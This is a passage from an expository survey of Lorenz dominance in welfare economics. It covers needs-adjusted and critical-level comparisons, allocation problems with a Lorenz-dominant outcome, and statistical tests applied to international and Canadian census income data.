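Stephen Jenkins and Peter Lambert assume that household type stops mattering at some very high income. Patrick Moyes assumes only that a needier household is never better off than a less needy one with the same income. Since the difference between them can then be arbitrarily large, one distribution can dominate another only if its proportion of needy households is no larger, which rules out many comparisons. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that Jenkins and Lambert's test turns into Moyes's as the income at which types stop mattering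 goes to infinity. Nakamura (2017), in *Sequential Comparisons of Generalized Lorenz Curves for Different Demographics*, restates the extended test as a series of comparisons between modified generalized Lorenz curves, which makes it easier to use, and applies it to Italian incomes.

"Needs" can also mean health, education or the area where someone lives. *A general rank-dependent approach for distributional comparisons* (Palmisano and Petrillo, 2021) extends the method to evaluators who worry most about inequality among the rich, on the grounds that gaps at the top can harm everyone else's prospects.

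When needs differ, lists of welfare levels can still be ordered, but income is no longer a reliable guide to welfare. The sequential criterion deals with this by adding one piece of information, a ranking of groups by need. That ranking is a judgment, so a government that regards a disabled person living alone as needier than a couple without disabilities will apply the criterion's stages in a different order from one that looks only at household size.

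### Different numbers of people

Generalized Lorenz dominance compares populations of different sizes by welfare per head, and Trannoy and Weymark object that this leads to trade-offs many people would find unpalatable. Ranking by average welfare makes one person with a welfare of 10.01 a better outcome than a million people with 10 each. Ranking by total welfare has the opposite problem. For any population of very happy people, there is a larger one that ranks higher even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

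Their alternative is the critical-level criterion, which adds people at the critical level to the smaller population instead of copying it. Copying would not be neutral, because doubling a population is an improvement if everyone is above the critical level. Once the populations are the same size, the theorem for a fixed population applies, so one list dominates another exactly when every critical-level welfare function with an increasing concave transformation of utility ranks the first at least as high as the second.

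Trannoy and Weymark compare the five utilities (5, 5, 10, 15, 25) with the four utilities (−20, 0, 20, 40). With a critical level of 10, the shorter list becomes (−20, 0, 10, 20, 40).

| | Running totals |
|---|---|
| (5, 5, 10, 15, 25) | 5, 10, 20, 35, 60 |
| Four utilities plus one at 10 | −20, −20, −10, 10, 50 |
| Four utilities plus one at 25 | −20, −20, 0, 25, 65 |

The five-person list dominates at any critical level up to 20. Above 20, the other list has the larger total and neither dominates. By the per-head criterion, the five-person list dominates at every critical level.

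If the critical level is known only to lie within a range, checking both ends is enough, which is not true of equivalence scales. The critical level affects the comparison only through a fixed number of extra people, whose contribution always rises with the level, so a ranking that holds at both ends holds everywhere in between. With a range from 0 to 20, the five-person list still dominates.

A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies that adding a person whose life is worth living makes things worse if their welfare is below that level, even if nobody else is affected. Someone who finds this unacceptable has to lower the critical level to zero, which brings back the repugnant conclusion.

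Here the disagreement is about the ordering itself. The per-head criterion and a critical-level criterion can rank the same two lists of welfare in opposite orders, even if every entry is measured correctly.

In practice the lists usually contain incomes, so users of the criterion must choose an income at which adding a person makes a list neither better nor worse. Trannoy and Weymark expect this income to be below the average in most societies, and probably below the poverty line. They find a range more attractive than a single level because there is no obvious figure.

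## Existence proofs: when one allocation Lorenz-dominates all the others

The generalized Lorenz criterion leaves many pairs of distributions unranked, so a planner choosing among several options usually can't rely on it alone. In some allocation problems, however, one feasible outcome weakly dominates all the others, so the planner can choose it even if the criterion can't rank the others against each other.

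Most problems have no Lorenz-dominant allocation. Suppose Ann and Bob share two items, $x$ and $y$. Ann values $x$ at 10 and $y$ at 2, while Bob values $x$ at 3 and $y$ at 1.

| Allocation | Ann's value | Bob's value | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets both | 12 | 0 | 0, 12 |
| Ann gets $x$, Bob gets $y$ | 10 | 1 | 1, 11 |
| Ann gets $y$, Bob gets $x$ | 2 | 3 | 2, 5 |
| Bob gets both | 0 | 4 | 0, 4 |

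A Lorenz-dominant outcome must maximize every running total at once. Here the poorer person can have at most 2 and the two people together at most 12, but no allocation achieves both. Utilitarianism therefore gives Ann both items, leximin gives her only $y$, and maximizing the product of the two values gives her only $x$. The problem can remain even when the total is fixed, because the Lorenz curves of two lists with the same total can cross, as they do for C = (1, 5, 6) and D = (2, 3, 7).

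If a Lorenz-dominant outcome exists, it has the highest feasible sum and product, ranks first by leximin, and, by Shorrocks's theorem, maximizes the sum of every increasing concave function. Conversely, an outcome that maximizes all these sums must be Lorenz-dominant. When such an outcome exists, people who accept the Pareto principle, anonymity and the transfer principle can disagree only about which options are feasible and what the list should measure.

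Finding such an outcome also means that absolute priority for the worst off costs nothing in total.

### An estate and its claimants

The simplest family of problems with a Lorenz-dominant outcome is dividing an estate too small to pay everyone's claim. Suppose three creditors claim 2, 6 and 10 from an estate of 12.

*Constrained equal awards* pays each creditor the same amount, up to their claim. Here that amount is 5, because 2 + 5 + 5 = 12. *Constrained equal losses* makes each creditor forgo the same amount, again up to their claim, so each loses 2 here. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* proposes a compromise that pays each creditor a baseline amount, up to their claim, and divides the rest in proportion to the unpaid parts of the claims.

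| Rule | Awards | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 2, 5, 5 | 2, 7, 12 |
| Compromise with a baseline of 3 | 2, 4.2, 5.8 | 2, 6.2, 12 |
| Proportional division | 1.33, 4, 6.67 | 1.33, 5.33, 12 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 4, 12 |

No division that respects the claims has a higher Lorenz curve than constrained equal awards at any point. The person with the smallest claim gets at most 2, so the poorest person has at most 2. The second-poorest person never has more than the richest, so the poorest two together have at most 2 plus half of the remaining 10, which is 7.

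The same reasoning works for any number of claimants. Because the list runs from poorest to richest, the steps between running totals never shrink, so the curve of these totals bends upwards and can't rise above a straight line between two of its points. Under constrained equal awards, the people who receive their full claims hold as much as they possibly can, and the others all receive equal amounts, so their part of the curve is a straight line.

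Kristof Bosmans and Luc Lauwers compared nine rules in this way in 2011. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism* adds that the compromise moves up the Lorenz ranking as the baseline rises, from proportional division at a baseline of 0 to constrained equal awards at a baseline of 5 in this example. It also states that every rule dominates constrained equal losses, but this is true only of rules under which a larger claim never brings a smaller award or a smaller loss. For example, constrained equal losses dominates the division (0, 2, 10), even though that division respects the claims.

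The result settles the dispute only for people who agree that equality should be measured in awards. Constrained equal losses makes losses perfectly equal, at 2 for each creditor, and proportional division makes the fraction of each claim recovered perfectly equal, at two thirds. A creditor who lent 10 can reasonably ask why the comparison should ignore the size of the loan.

### Groups that can walk away

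In an estate problem, each person's claim limits what that person can receive. In a society whose members are free to leave, groups also limit how income can be divided. Dutta and Ray (1989), in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints*, consider people who believe in equality but act selfishly. If they divide everything equally, some group may earn more on its own, and its departure would break up the society.

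A *cooperative game* assigns to each group $S$ a worth $v(S)$, which is the amount that its members could produce without anyone else. The *core* is the set of divisions of the total in which every group receives at least its worth, so that no group gains by leaving. The game is *convex* if

$$v(S) + v(T) \ \le\ v(S \cup T) + v(S \cap T) \quad \text{for all groups } S \text{ and } T.$$

This condition means that a person adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one inside it. Dutta and Ray prove that the core of every convex game contains a division that Lorenz-dominates all the others in the core. Their algorithm finds it as follows:

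1. Find the group with the highest worth per member, taking the largest such group if there is a tie, and pay each member that average.
2. Set these people aside, and count the worth of any remaining group as what it would add to the people already paid.
3. Repeat both steps until everyone has a payment.

One of their games has three people, who could earn 4, 6 and 8 alone. Persons 1 and 2 could earn 11 together, persons 1 and 3 could earn 12, persons 2 and 3 could earn 15, and all three could earn 21. Equal division would give each of them 7, and person 3 would leave. Person 3 alone has the highest earnings per person of any group, so person 3 gets 8. Person 2 would add 15 − 8 = 7 to person 3's earnings, person 1 would add 12 − 8 = 4, and the two together would add 13, or 6.5 each. The highest of these averages is 7, so person 2 gets 7 and person 1 gets the remaining 6.

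The division (6, 7, 8) has running totals of 6, 13 and 21. In any core division, persons 2 and 3 together get at least 15, so person 1, and therefore the poorest person, gets at most 6. Person 3 gets at least 8, so the other two, and therefore the poorest two, get at most 13 together. Dutta and Ray prove the general theorem by turning any other core division into theirs through progressive transfers. The straight-line argument also works, because at the end of each round the people who have received shares so far hold exactly what they could get without the others, and everyone who receives a share in the same round gets the same amount.

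How equal the result is depends on what people could do alone. In another of their examples, three people who start with 100, 5 and 2 can pay for a public good. Buying $y$ units costs $y$ and gives each person a benefit of $2\sqrt{y}$. Together they do best to buy 9 units, which gives each a benefit of 6. The Lorenz-dominant core division charges them 5, 3 and 1, so the richest person pays 5% of their money and the poorest pays 50%. The richest person would leave if they had to pay more than 5, because they could buy one unit alone and end up with 101, counting the benefit, which is the same as they have after paying 5 towards the shared good.

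The Shapley value, which pays each person their average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form, does worse here. It charges everyone 3, although the economist Paul Champsaur had described it as equitable. An egalitarian may object that the rich person's ability to withdraw is irrelevant to fairness. No existence theorem answers this objection, because the definition of the core takes such threats as given.

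Dutta and Ray doubt some of these threats because members of a breakaway group who also believe in equality would have to divide their own worth by the same egalitarian rule. In the three-person game, (6.25, 6.5, 8.25) is outside the core because persons 2 and 3 get 14.75 and could earn 15 on their own. But they would have to divide the 15 into 7 and 8, which would leave person 3 worse off by 0.25, so the threat is not credible. Once such divisions count as stable, (6, 7, 8) no longer dominates every stable division, since its running totals cross those of (6.25, 6.5, 8.25). Dutta and Ray show that this broader approach selects at most one division in any game, convex or not, and none in some games.

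### An auction that earns nothing

In 2016–17, the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned radio spectrum to mobile companies. In one area of Illinois and Wisconsin, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid $12.2 million for the blocks they won but paid nothing.

The auction's final stage used the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule, which charges each buyer for the loss they cause the other buyers, so a buyer who displaces nobody pays nothing. The rule gives every buyer a reason to bid honestly and allocates the goods to the buyers who value them most, but it can leave the seller with no share of the gains.

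*Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, from November 2026, looks for the most equal division of these gains among the outcomes in the core, where the seller and any group of buyers cannot all do better by making a side deal. In its main example, a seller has three identical licences, and two buyers who want one each value it at 10 and 8. Nobody competes for the third licence, so under VCG both buyers pay nothing, and the payoffs to the seller and the two buyers are (0, 10, 8). The Lorenz-dominant payoffs are (6, 6, 6), with the buyers paying 4 and 2.

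The theorem requires that buyers be *substitutes*, which means that the loss from removing a group of buyers is at least the sum of the losses from removing each of them alone. A buyer's marginal contribution $m_i$ is the surplus that would disappear without that buyer. No core division can pay a buyer more than $m_i$, and if buyers are substitutes, any division that respects these caps and gives nobody a negative payoff is in the core. The problem then has the same form as the division of an estate. The estate is the total surplus $W$, each buyer claims $m_i$, and the seller claims all of it. The common level $\sigma$ solves

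$$\sigma + \sum_i \min(\sigma, m_i) = W,$$

and each buyer receives $\min(\sigma, m_i)$. The seller receives $\sigma$, which is never less than an equal share of the surplus.

The caps bind in a second example with two goods. One buyer values the first good at 60, and two others value the second at 40 and 30. The surplus is 100, and the buyers' marginal contributions are 60, 10 and 0. The VCG payoffs to the seller and the three buyers are (30, 60, 10, 0), while the Lorenz-dominant payoffs are (45, 45, 10, 0). The first buyer now pays 15 instead of nothing.

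The drawback is that buyers no longer have a reason to bid truthfully. In the licence example, suppose the buyer with a value of 10 reports 4. The reported surplus is then 12, and the rule divides it into (4, 4, 4). The buyer's reported value equals the assigned payoff, so the buyer pays nothing and keeps the full 10 instead of 6. The article shows more generally that if buyers' values can vary widely enough, any efficient, stable and truthful auction must charge the VCG payments. Such an auction can therefore always produce the Lorenz-dominant division only if the seller does at least as well as every buyer under VCG, whatever the buyers' values.

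The article therefore replaces the auction rule with bargaining. The seller proposes a division, and the buyers accept or reject it in turn. A buyer who rejects leaves with the larger of two payoffs. The first is the amount the seller asked for, capped at the buyer's marginal contribution. The second is what remains of the surplus after the seller receives that amount and every other buyer receives the same amount, capped at their own marginal contribution. Suppose the surplus is 100 and the buyers' marginal contributions are 60 and 20, so that the Lorenz-dominant payoffs are (40, 40, 20). If the seller asks for 60, the first buyer can leave with 60. If the seller asks for only 30, hoping to reduce the payoff from rejecting, the first buyer can leave with 100 − 30 − 20 = 50. If the seller asks for 40, both calculations give the first buyer 40. Every equilibrium gives payoffs of (40, 40, 20).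 But the players must know the marginal contributions beforehand, and a government running an auction usually doesn't.

The list also gives the seller one entry, like any buyer. The article defends this when the seller is a government, whose revenue belongs to the public. It's less clear why a private seller should be entitled to as much as the best-off buyer, or why a government acting for millions of people should get only one entry.

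### Equal chances of a match

When something can't be split, a lottery can still divide the chances of getting it. In *Random Matching Under Dichotomous Preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2004) study two groups of people who want partners from the other group. Each person finds every possible partner either acceptable or unacceptable, and likes all acceptable partners equally. A person's entry in the list is the probability of getting an acceptable partner. They prove that one list of probabilities Lorenz-dominates all the others, and that nobody gains by lying about who is acceptable, even by coordinating with others in the same group. The results also cover the assignment of objects to people.

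Suppose that persons 1 and 2 accept only object $a$, and person 3 accepts $a$ or $b$. The Lorenz-dominant probabilities of getting an acceptable object are (1/2, 1/2, 1). Person 3 always gets $b$, and a coin toss between persons 1 and 2 decides who gets $a$. The probabilities of persons 1 and 2 can add up to at most 1, because they share one object. The poorest person therefore has at most 1/2 and the poorest two have at most 1 in total. All three have at most 2 in total because there are only two objects. The probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 1) reach all three bounds. If all three people instead had an equal chance of $a$, and person 3 got $b$ after losing the draw, the probabilities would be (1/3, 1/3, 1), because $b$ is wasted whenever person 3 wins $a$.

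A mirror image of Dutta and Ray's algorithm finds the solution. It starts with the group that has the fewest objects per person (here persons 1 and 2, with half an object each), fixes their probabilities, and then repeats the calculation for everyone else.

The probabilities measure how well people do only if acceptable partners are equally good. If person 3 strongly preferred $a$ to $b$, the list of probabilities would not show it, and a probability of 1 would overstate how well person 3 does.

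### Items that nobody can split

Without a lottery, each item has to go whole to one person, and rounding can destroy an exact solution. In *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations*, Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2020) prove that a Lorenz-dominant allocation still exists if people have *matroid-rank* valuations, meaning that an extra item adds either 0 or 1 to a person's value and never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it.

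Their example is a museum that assigns shifts to students. Each student wants as many shifts as possible, within limits such as two a week, and doesn't care which ones. *Multilevel Fair Allocation with Matroid-Rank Preferences* (Lucet, Benabbou and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples. A hospital may want as many doses of the vaccines it approves as it can store, and a research group may value a set of offices by how many of its members get an office they find acceptable.

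Suppose there is one museum shift each day from Monday to Friday. One student can work only on Monday, another on Monday or Tuesday, and a third on any day from Tuesday to Friday. The Lorenz-dominant allocation gives them 1, 1 and 3 shifts. Giving Tuesday to the third student instead would still fill all five shifts, but the second student would have none, and the running totals, starting from the student with the fewest shifts, would fall from 1, 2, 5 to 0, 1, 5.

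A Lorenz-dominant allocation has several other properties that fair division researchers want. *Yankee Swap* (2022), which presents a simple and fast way to find such an allocation, lists them. The allocation maximizes both the sum and the product of people's values. Nobody would envy another person's bundle if any single item were removed from it. Each person gets at least half of their *maximin share*, the most that the worst-off person could get if everyone had that person's valuation. Babaioff and colleagues show that people get their full maximin share if a bundle's value is just the number of acceptable items in it.

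When items can't be divided, more than one allocation can be Lorenz-dominant. If two students want the same shift, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both Lorenz-dominant. Babaioff and colleagues break ties with a priority order fixed in advance, and prove that honest reporting is then the best strategy for everyone. *Truthful and Fair Mechanisms for Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2021) extends the result to groups of people who coordinate their reports. If the priority order is drawn at random, nobody envies anyone before the draw.

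Truthfulness depends on values being 0 or 1. If acceptable items can be worth slightly more than 1, up to $1+\varepsilon$, people can gain a little by lying about which items they want, and no truthful method can always reach the highest total. Babaioff and colleagues give a partial solution for very small $\varepsilon$ when values are additive. Their method holds back one or two items at random and assigns them in reverse priority order, so anyone who lies risks losing a whole item to gain at most a small amount of value. The total value is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the highest possible.

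An allocation can be fair at one level of an organization and unfair at another. Lucet and colleagues describe a university that gives two offices to one department and four to another, which then gives all four to one of its two labs. The department totals are (2, 4) however the second department divides its offices between its labs, so Lucet and colleagues require fairness separately at each level. Their faster algorithm guarantees efficiency, but they can show its fairness only in tests.

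#### Moving teachers between schools

India's Right to Education Act of 2009 sets a minimum number of teachers for each school and requires authorities to move teachers from schools with too many to schools with too few. *Teacher transfers* (Mishra, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) models this problem with three conditions: teachers move only to schools they accept, no school goes from a surplus to a deficit, and none goes from a deficit to a surplus.

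The list contains the schools' remaining deficits. Because deficits are bad, the comparison starts with the largest entries rather than the smallest. One list is better if, for every $k$, its $k$ largest deficits add up to no more than those of the other list. Minimizing the largest deficit can conflict with minimizing the total. For example, if the feasible pairs of deficits were all those in which twice the first plus the second is at least 30, then (15, 0) would have the smallest total and (10, 10) the smallest maximum. Mishra and colleagues prove that their model's conditions rule out such conflicts, and that a Lorenz-dominant transfer of whole teachers always exists.

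One approach applies Dutta and Ray's method as if teachers were divisible, then rounds the answer. The rounded solution must send teachers only to schools they accept. Suppose seven schools lack five teachers each, and five teachers can move. One accepts only schools 1 and 2, two accept any of schools 1 to 5, one accepts only school 6, and one accepts school 6 or 7. The fractional solution leaves schools 1 to 5 with deficits of 4.4 and schools 6 and 7 with deficits of 4. In whole numbers, two of the first five schools must keep a deficit of 5. These can be schools 1 and 5 but not schools 1 and 2, because schools 3, 4 and 5 would then need three teachers and only two would go there.

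Mishra and colleagues treat the rounding as a flow through a network whose capacities are whole numbers. If such a network allows a fractional flow of a given size, it also allows a whole-number flow of the same size, so a suitable rounding always exists. This rounding leaves the schools in each group with deficits that differ by at most one, so no whole-number deficits with the same total are more equal.

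The method also gives teachers no reason to lie, as long as a fixed order decides between equally good transfers. Suppose a teacher who stays put after an honest report could get an acceptable school by lying. The other teachers' reports don't change, so both transfers are feasible under either report. Both must therefore be Lorenz-dominant, and the fixed order would pick the same one each time, which contradicts the supposition.

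The planner may still want a different list, because a deficit of two teachers probably matters more in a school that needs four than in one that needs forty. Both count as 2 in the model.

### Breaking ties in a matching market

*Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market*, from June 2026, uses Lorenz-dominant lists only to break ties. Workers and firms rank one another, often with ties, and the outcome gives each pair a probability of working together. The outcome should be stable, meaning that no worker and firm could both gain by shifting a little probability towards each other, and fair to partners who are equally good.

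A coin toss between two stable matchings may be unstable. In one of the article's examples, three workers and three firms have two stable matchings, one that gives every worker their first choice and one that gives every firm its first choice. If a coin decides between them, worker 1 and firm 2 each get their first or third choice with equal probability. They are each other's second choice, so both would gain by replacing some of their chance of getting their third choice with a chance of being matched to each other.

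The article's solution starts from a single worker or firm choosing among bundles of probabilities that it likes equally well. If the valuations are *M♮-concave*, one of these bundles Lorenz-dominates the rest. Under this condition, one can move a unit from one bundle to another, perhaps in exchange for a different unit, without lowering the combined value of the two. A worker who likes three firms equally and can fill one job chooses (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first firm is available only with probability 1/5, the worker chooses (1/5, 2/5, 2/5), which is the constrained equal awards division of an estate of 1 among claims of 1/5, 1 and 1.

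This rule resolves every tie with a definite choice that changes gradually as availability changes. The article can then use a theorem by Ahmet Alkan and David Gale to prove that stable and fair outcomes always exist. A lottery over stable matchings can implement any such outcome.

Lorenz dominance here applies only to how one worker or firm spreads its probabilities among partners. It doesn't imply that workers have similar chances of a job. A chooser may also prefer one lottery to another even when both give each partner the same probability. Suppose a school with two seats prefers classes of mixed types, and students $a$ and $b$ are of one type and $c$ is of another. One coin toss admits either $a$ and $c$ together or $b$ alone, and another admits either $a$ and $b$ together or $c$ alone. Every student has a one-in-two chance under both, but the school prefers the first because it can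 produce a mixed class.

### Why the proofs work and where they fail

In all these problems, the limits on what people can receive are limits on group totals. In a convex game, each group must receive at least a certain amount. In the matching example, each group can receive at most as many objects as it can use at once. The limits on different groups are also related to each other in a special way.

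Suppose that a core division $x$ of a convex game gives groups $S$ and $T$ exactly their worth, and write $x(S)$ for the total that $S$ receives. Then

$$x(S \cup T) + x(S \cap T) = v(S) + v(T) \le v(S \cup T) + v(S \cap T).$$

The core also requires $x(S \cup T) \ge v(S \cup T)$ and $x(S \cap T) \ge v(S \cap T)$, so both must be equalities. If two overlapping groups are at their limits, so are their union and their overlap. The algorithm can therefore handle groups one at a time without revisiting earlier decisions. For ceilings, as in matching, the inequalities are reversed and the argument is otherwise the same.

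One of Dutta and Ray's examples shows what happens without this property. Four people have 10 to divide. Person 4 could earn 4 alone, 6 with person 2, and 7 with person 3, but persons 2, 3 and 4 together could earn only 8.5. Convexity would require at least 6 + 7 − 4 = 9. The core contains both of these divisions:

| Core division | Running totals |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | 1, 3, 6, 10 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5) | 1.5, 3, 5.5, 10 |

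No core division has the better figure at every point. For the poorest three to have 6, person 4 must get exactly 4. Persons 2 and 3 then need at least 2 and 3, or they would leave with person 4, which leaves only 1 for person 1. Leximin ranks the division that starts with 1.5 higher, while someone who mainly wants to limit the richest person's share prefers the one that ends with 4.

The core of an auction can also lack a Lorenz-dominant division. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* gives an example with three goods and three buyers who are not substitutes. Its core includes the divisions (4.5, 2.5, 0.5, 4.5) and (5, 2, 1, 4), with the seller listed first. The poorest player gets more in the second, but the poorest three together get more in the first, and no core division Lorenz-dominates both.

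Ann and Bob's problem lacks a Lorenz-dominant allocation for another reason. In the other problems, giving one person a unit takes at most a unit from somebody else, so equalizing never reduces the total. Here, giving $x$ to Bob instead of Ann takes 10 from her and adds 3 to him. The conflict between deficits of (15, 0) and (10, 10) arises in the same way, since lowering the first school's deficit by 5 raises the second's by 10. When one side's gain can be smaller than the other's loss, moving towards equality may worsen the total, and the planner has to decide how much equality is worth. For such problems, computer scientists usually search for a set of Lorenz-efficient options instead of a single dominant one.

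The structure is sufficient for a Lorenz-dominant outcome but not necessary. *Fair Combinatorial Auctions* includes an auction with two goods in which one buyer values only the pair, at 2, and two others each want one good, also valued at 2. The buyers are not substitutes, and the VCG payoffs (0, 0, 2, 2) are unstable because the seller and the first buyer could earn 2 together. Yet (2, 0, 1, 1) is in the core and Lorenz-dominates every other core division. Without a theorem, one can check a particular problem by finding the leximin outcome and testing whether any feasible outcome has a higher running total at any point.

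## Measured distributions: comparing countries, groups and years

Researchers estimate a country's Lorenz curve from a survey or a sample of census records, and a different sample would have produced a slightly different curve. Two estimated curves can therefore cross by chance when the true curves do not.

A small difference in measured income shares can determine whether one country Lorenz-dominates another. Simon Kuznets published income shares for twelve countries around 1950, which Schwartz and Winship reprint. At five of the six points in the table, the poorer part of the population held a larger share of income in Great Britain than in the United States. At the sixth, the poorest 95% held 79.1% in Great Britain and 79.6% in the United States, so the curves cross. If that half-point difference is a measurement error, Great Britain may Lorenz-dominate the United States.

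### From a sample to a verdict

Beach and Davidson (2025), in *Empirically Implementing a Social Welfare Inference Framework*, sort the sample by income and split it into ten groups of equal size. Dividing each group's average income by ten and adding up the results from the poorest group upward gives ten points on the generalized Lorenz curve. Adding up the groups' shares of total income in the same way gives the corresponding points on the Lorenz curve.

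Each point needs a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. For the generalized curve, Beach and Davidson's formulas simplify to

$$\text{SE}\big(GL(p)\big) = \frac{\text{sd}\big(\min(Y, t_p)\big)}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $Y$ is income, $N$ is the number of people in the sample and $t_p$ is the highest income among the poorest fraction $p$. The capped function $\min(Y, t)$ is the one that linked the curves to concave welfare functions. For the Lorenz curve, the mean $\mu$ is also an estimate, and the standard error becomes

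$$\text{SE}\big(L(p)\big) = \frac{\text{sd}\big(\min(Y, t_p) - L(p)\,Y\big)}{\mu\sqrt{N}}.$$

Neither formula assumes anything about the shape of the income distribution. The standard error of the cut-off $t_p$ is harder to estimate because it depends on how many people have incomes close to the cut-off. Beach and Davidson therefore compare the average incomes of the tenths rather than the incomes that separate them. If a survey deliberately over-samples some groups, Beach (2023), in *Quantile Tool Box Measures for Empirical Analysis and for Testing Distributional Comparisons*, recommends replacing each sum with a weighted one.

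To compare two independent samples, one first tests all the points jointly. The test statistic combines the ten differences between the curves and allows for the correlation between neighbouring points, which depend on many of the same people. If the statistic is below its critical value, the curves do not differ significantly.

If it is above, one divides the difference at each point by its standard error. In a single comparison, a ratio above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With ten independent comparisons, the chance that at least one ratio passes 1.96 by luck is about 40%. Beach and Davidson therefore use a threshold of 3.254 for ten points and 3.190 for nine. A Lorenz curve has nine points to test, since the last is always 100%. One curve dominates if it is significantly higher at one or more points and significantly lower at none. If the differences are significant in both directions,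 the curves cross.

Their Canadian census figures, which measure inequality separately among women and among men, show how the rule works. In 2000, the poorest tenth of women held 1.19% of all women's income, and the poorest tenth of men held 1.31% of men's. The women's curve stayed below the men's up to the eighth point, but at the ninth it was higher, with a cumulative share of 72.2% against 71.9%. That gap is 4.3 times its standard error, so by the rule the curves cross. In 2020, the women's curve was higher at every point except the first, where women had 1.56% and men 1.58%. That gap is only 1.7 times its standard error, so by the rule women's incomes Lorenz-dominate men's, although the estimated curves cross.

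This rule is fairly lenient, because it treats an insignificant difference in the wrong direction as no difference. A stricter test would assume no dominance unless one curve were significantly higher at every point. Large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial crossing becomes significant.

Comparing Lorenz curves at ten points can also miss a crossing inside a single tenth. Beach and Davidson suggest using narrower groups at the two ends of the distribution. In their experience, two crossings are rare, and they have never seen more than two with tenths or twentieths.

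### How many pairs of countries the curves can rank

Kuznets's twelve countries form 66 pairs. Schwartz and Winship found that the Lorenz curves cross in 50 of them, so Lorenz dominance ranks only 16, or 24%. They found similar results with other data. Atkinson had cited the Kuznets data in his 1970 article.

Many of the crossings involve the poorest fifth. Mexico had the highest Gini coefficient of the twelve countries, at 0.54, compared with 0.43 for Sweden. But the poorest fifth held 4.4% of income in Mexico and only 3.2% in Sweden, so neither country Lorenz-dominates the other. Mexico's curve lies below those of six other countries and crosses the remaining five.

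Generalized Lorenz dominance ranks many more pairs, at least when countries differ in wealth. Moore's figure of 82–84% of pairs comes from *Rank dominance and international comparisons of income distributions* (Bishop, Formby and Thistle, *European Economic Review*, 1991). Moore points out that some of the most interesting pairs were among those left unranked. Japan's distribution dominated those of 16 other countries but was unranked against nine.

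Rank dominance alone had already ordered most of these pairs. Bishop and his co-authors, quoted by Moore, attribute much of the criterion's power to "efficiency preference rather than equity preference", meaning a preference for larger incomes rather than more equal ones.

The transfer principle mattered much more in a study of countries with similar average incomes, probably because a rich country is less often ahead at every rank when the others are nearly as rich. *International Comparisons of Welfare and Poverty* (Bishop, Formby and Smith, 1993) compared ten western countries using the Luxembourg Income Study, a collection of national surveys. Rank dominance ordered just over half of the pairs, and generalized Lorenz dominance ordered another 25%. When the study compared only the lower ends of the distributions, which is enough for judging poverty, it could rank up to 98% of the pairs.

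Comparisons over time use the same methods. Sakano, Formby and Bishop, in *Lorenz and Stochastic Dominance Comparisons of European Income Distribution*, found that incomes became significantly more unequal in Sweden and the United Kingdom and more equal in the Netherlands. The Lorenz curves for Germany and France did not change significantly. Standards of living had not converged by the mid-1980s, as measured by rank dominance and generalized Lorenz dominance.

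### Canadian incomes from 2000 to 2020

Beach and Davidson apply all three criteria to the public files of four Canadian censuses, which record incomes in 2000, 2005, 2015 and 2020. They leave out the 2011 census because Statistics Canada changed its methods that year. Their samples include adults who were not in school and had an income of at least $1,000. Each sample contains between 254,607 and 345,002 people for each sex and year. All amounts are in 2020 Canadian dollars.

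| | 2000 | 2005 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women: average income | $35,317 | $39,549 | $46,225 | $49,594 |
| Women: share of the poorest half | 21.3% | 20.3% | 20.1% | 23.1% |
| Women: share of the richest tenth | 27.8% | 31.7% | 32.1% | 28.7% |
| Men: average income | $56,263 | $64,219 | $69,274 | $67,368 |
| Men: share of the poorest half | 22.6% | 19.7% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Men: share of the richest tenth | 28.1% | 36.0% | 36.9% | 32.8% |

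For both sexes, the Lorenz curve fell from 2000 to 2005, fell slightly further by 2015 and rose sharply by 2020. Women's incomes nevertheless rose in every tenth from 2000 to 2005 and again from 2005 to 2015. The 2015 distribution of women's incomes was therefore worse than the 2000 distribution under the version of the criterion that compares shares, but better under the version that compares amounts.

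Beach and Davidson also conclude that well-being, as measured by generalized Lorenz dominance, improved for both sexes in all three periods. Their published figures for men do not support this, because the standard errors for the generalized curves are ten times too large. For example, the poorest tenth of women in 2000 had an average income of $4,212, with a standard error of $24. The first point on the generalized curve is a tenth of that average, $421, so its standard error should be $2.40, but the table lists $24.

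The joint tests show the same mistake. The generalized curve contains the same information as the averages of the ten groups, so both should give the same test statistic. For men between 2005 and 2015, the statistic is 1,457 for the averages and 14.55 for the curve. The statistic for the averages is about 100 times larger for both sexes in every period. As a result, Beach and Davidson report that men in every tenth of the distribution had significantly higher incomes in 2015 than in 2005, but the generalized curve did not change significantly.

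With the standard errors corrected, the verdicts are as follows. "Higher" means that the later distribution dominates.

| | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–20 | 2000–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women: rank dominance | higher | higher | crossing | higher |
| Women: generalized Lorenz dominance | higher | higher | higher | higher |
| Women: Lorenz dominance | less equal | less equal | more equal | crossing |
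| Men: rank dominance | crossing | higher | crossing | higher |
| Men: generalized Lorenz dominance | crossing | higher | crossing | higher |
| Men: Lorenz dominance | less equal | less equal | more equal | crossing |

The correction strengthens the results for women and changes two of those for men. Between 2015 and 2020, the first nine points on the men's generalized curve rose, but average income fell by $1,906, or 8.4 times its standard error, which rules out dominance. Between 2000 and 2005, average income rose, but the income of the poorest fifth of men fell by 3.5 times the standard error.

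The fall in inequality after 2015 may not last. The poorest tenth of men received 40% more in 2020 than in 2015, and the poorest tenth of women 43% more. Beach and Davidson think these increases probably reflect the federal government's large support payments during the COVID-19 pandemic.

#### A change in how the files record high incomes

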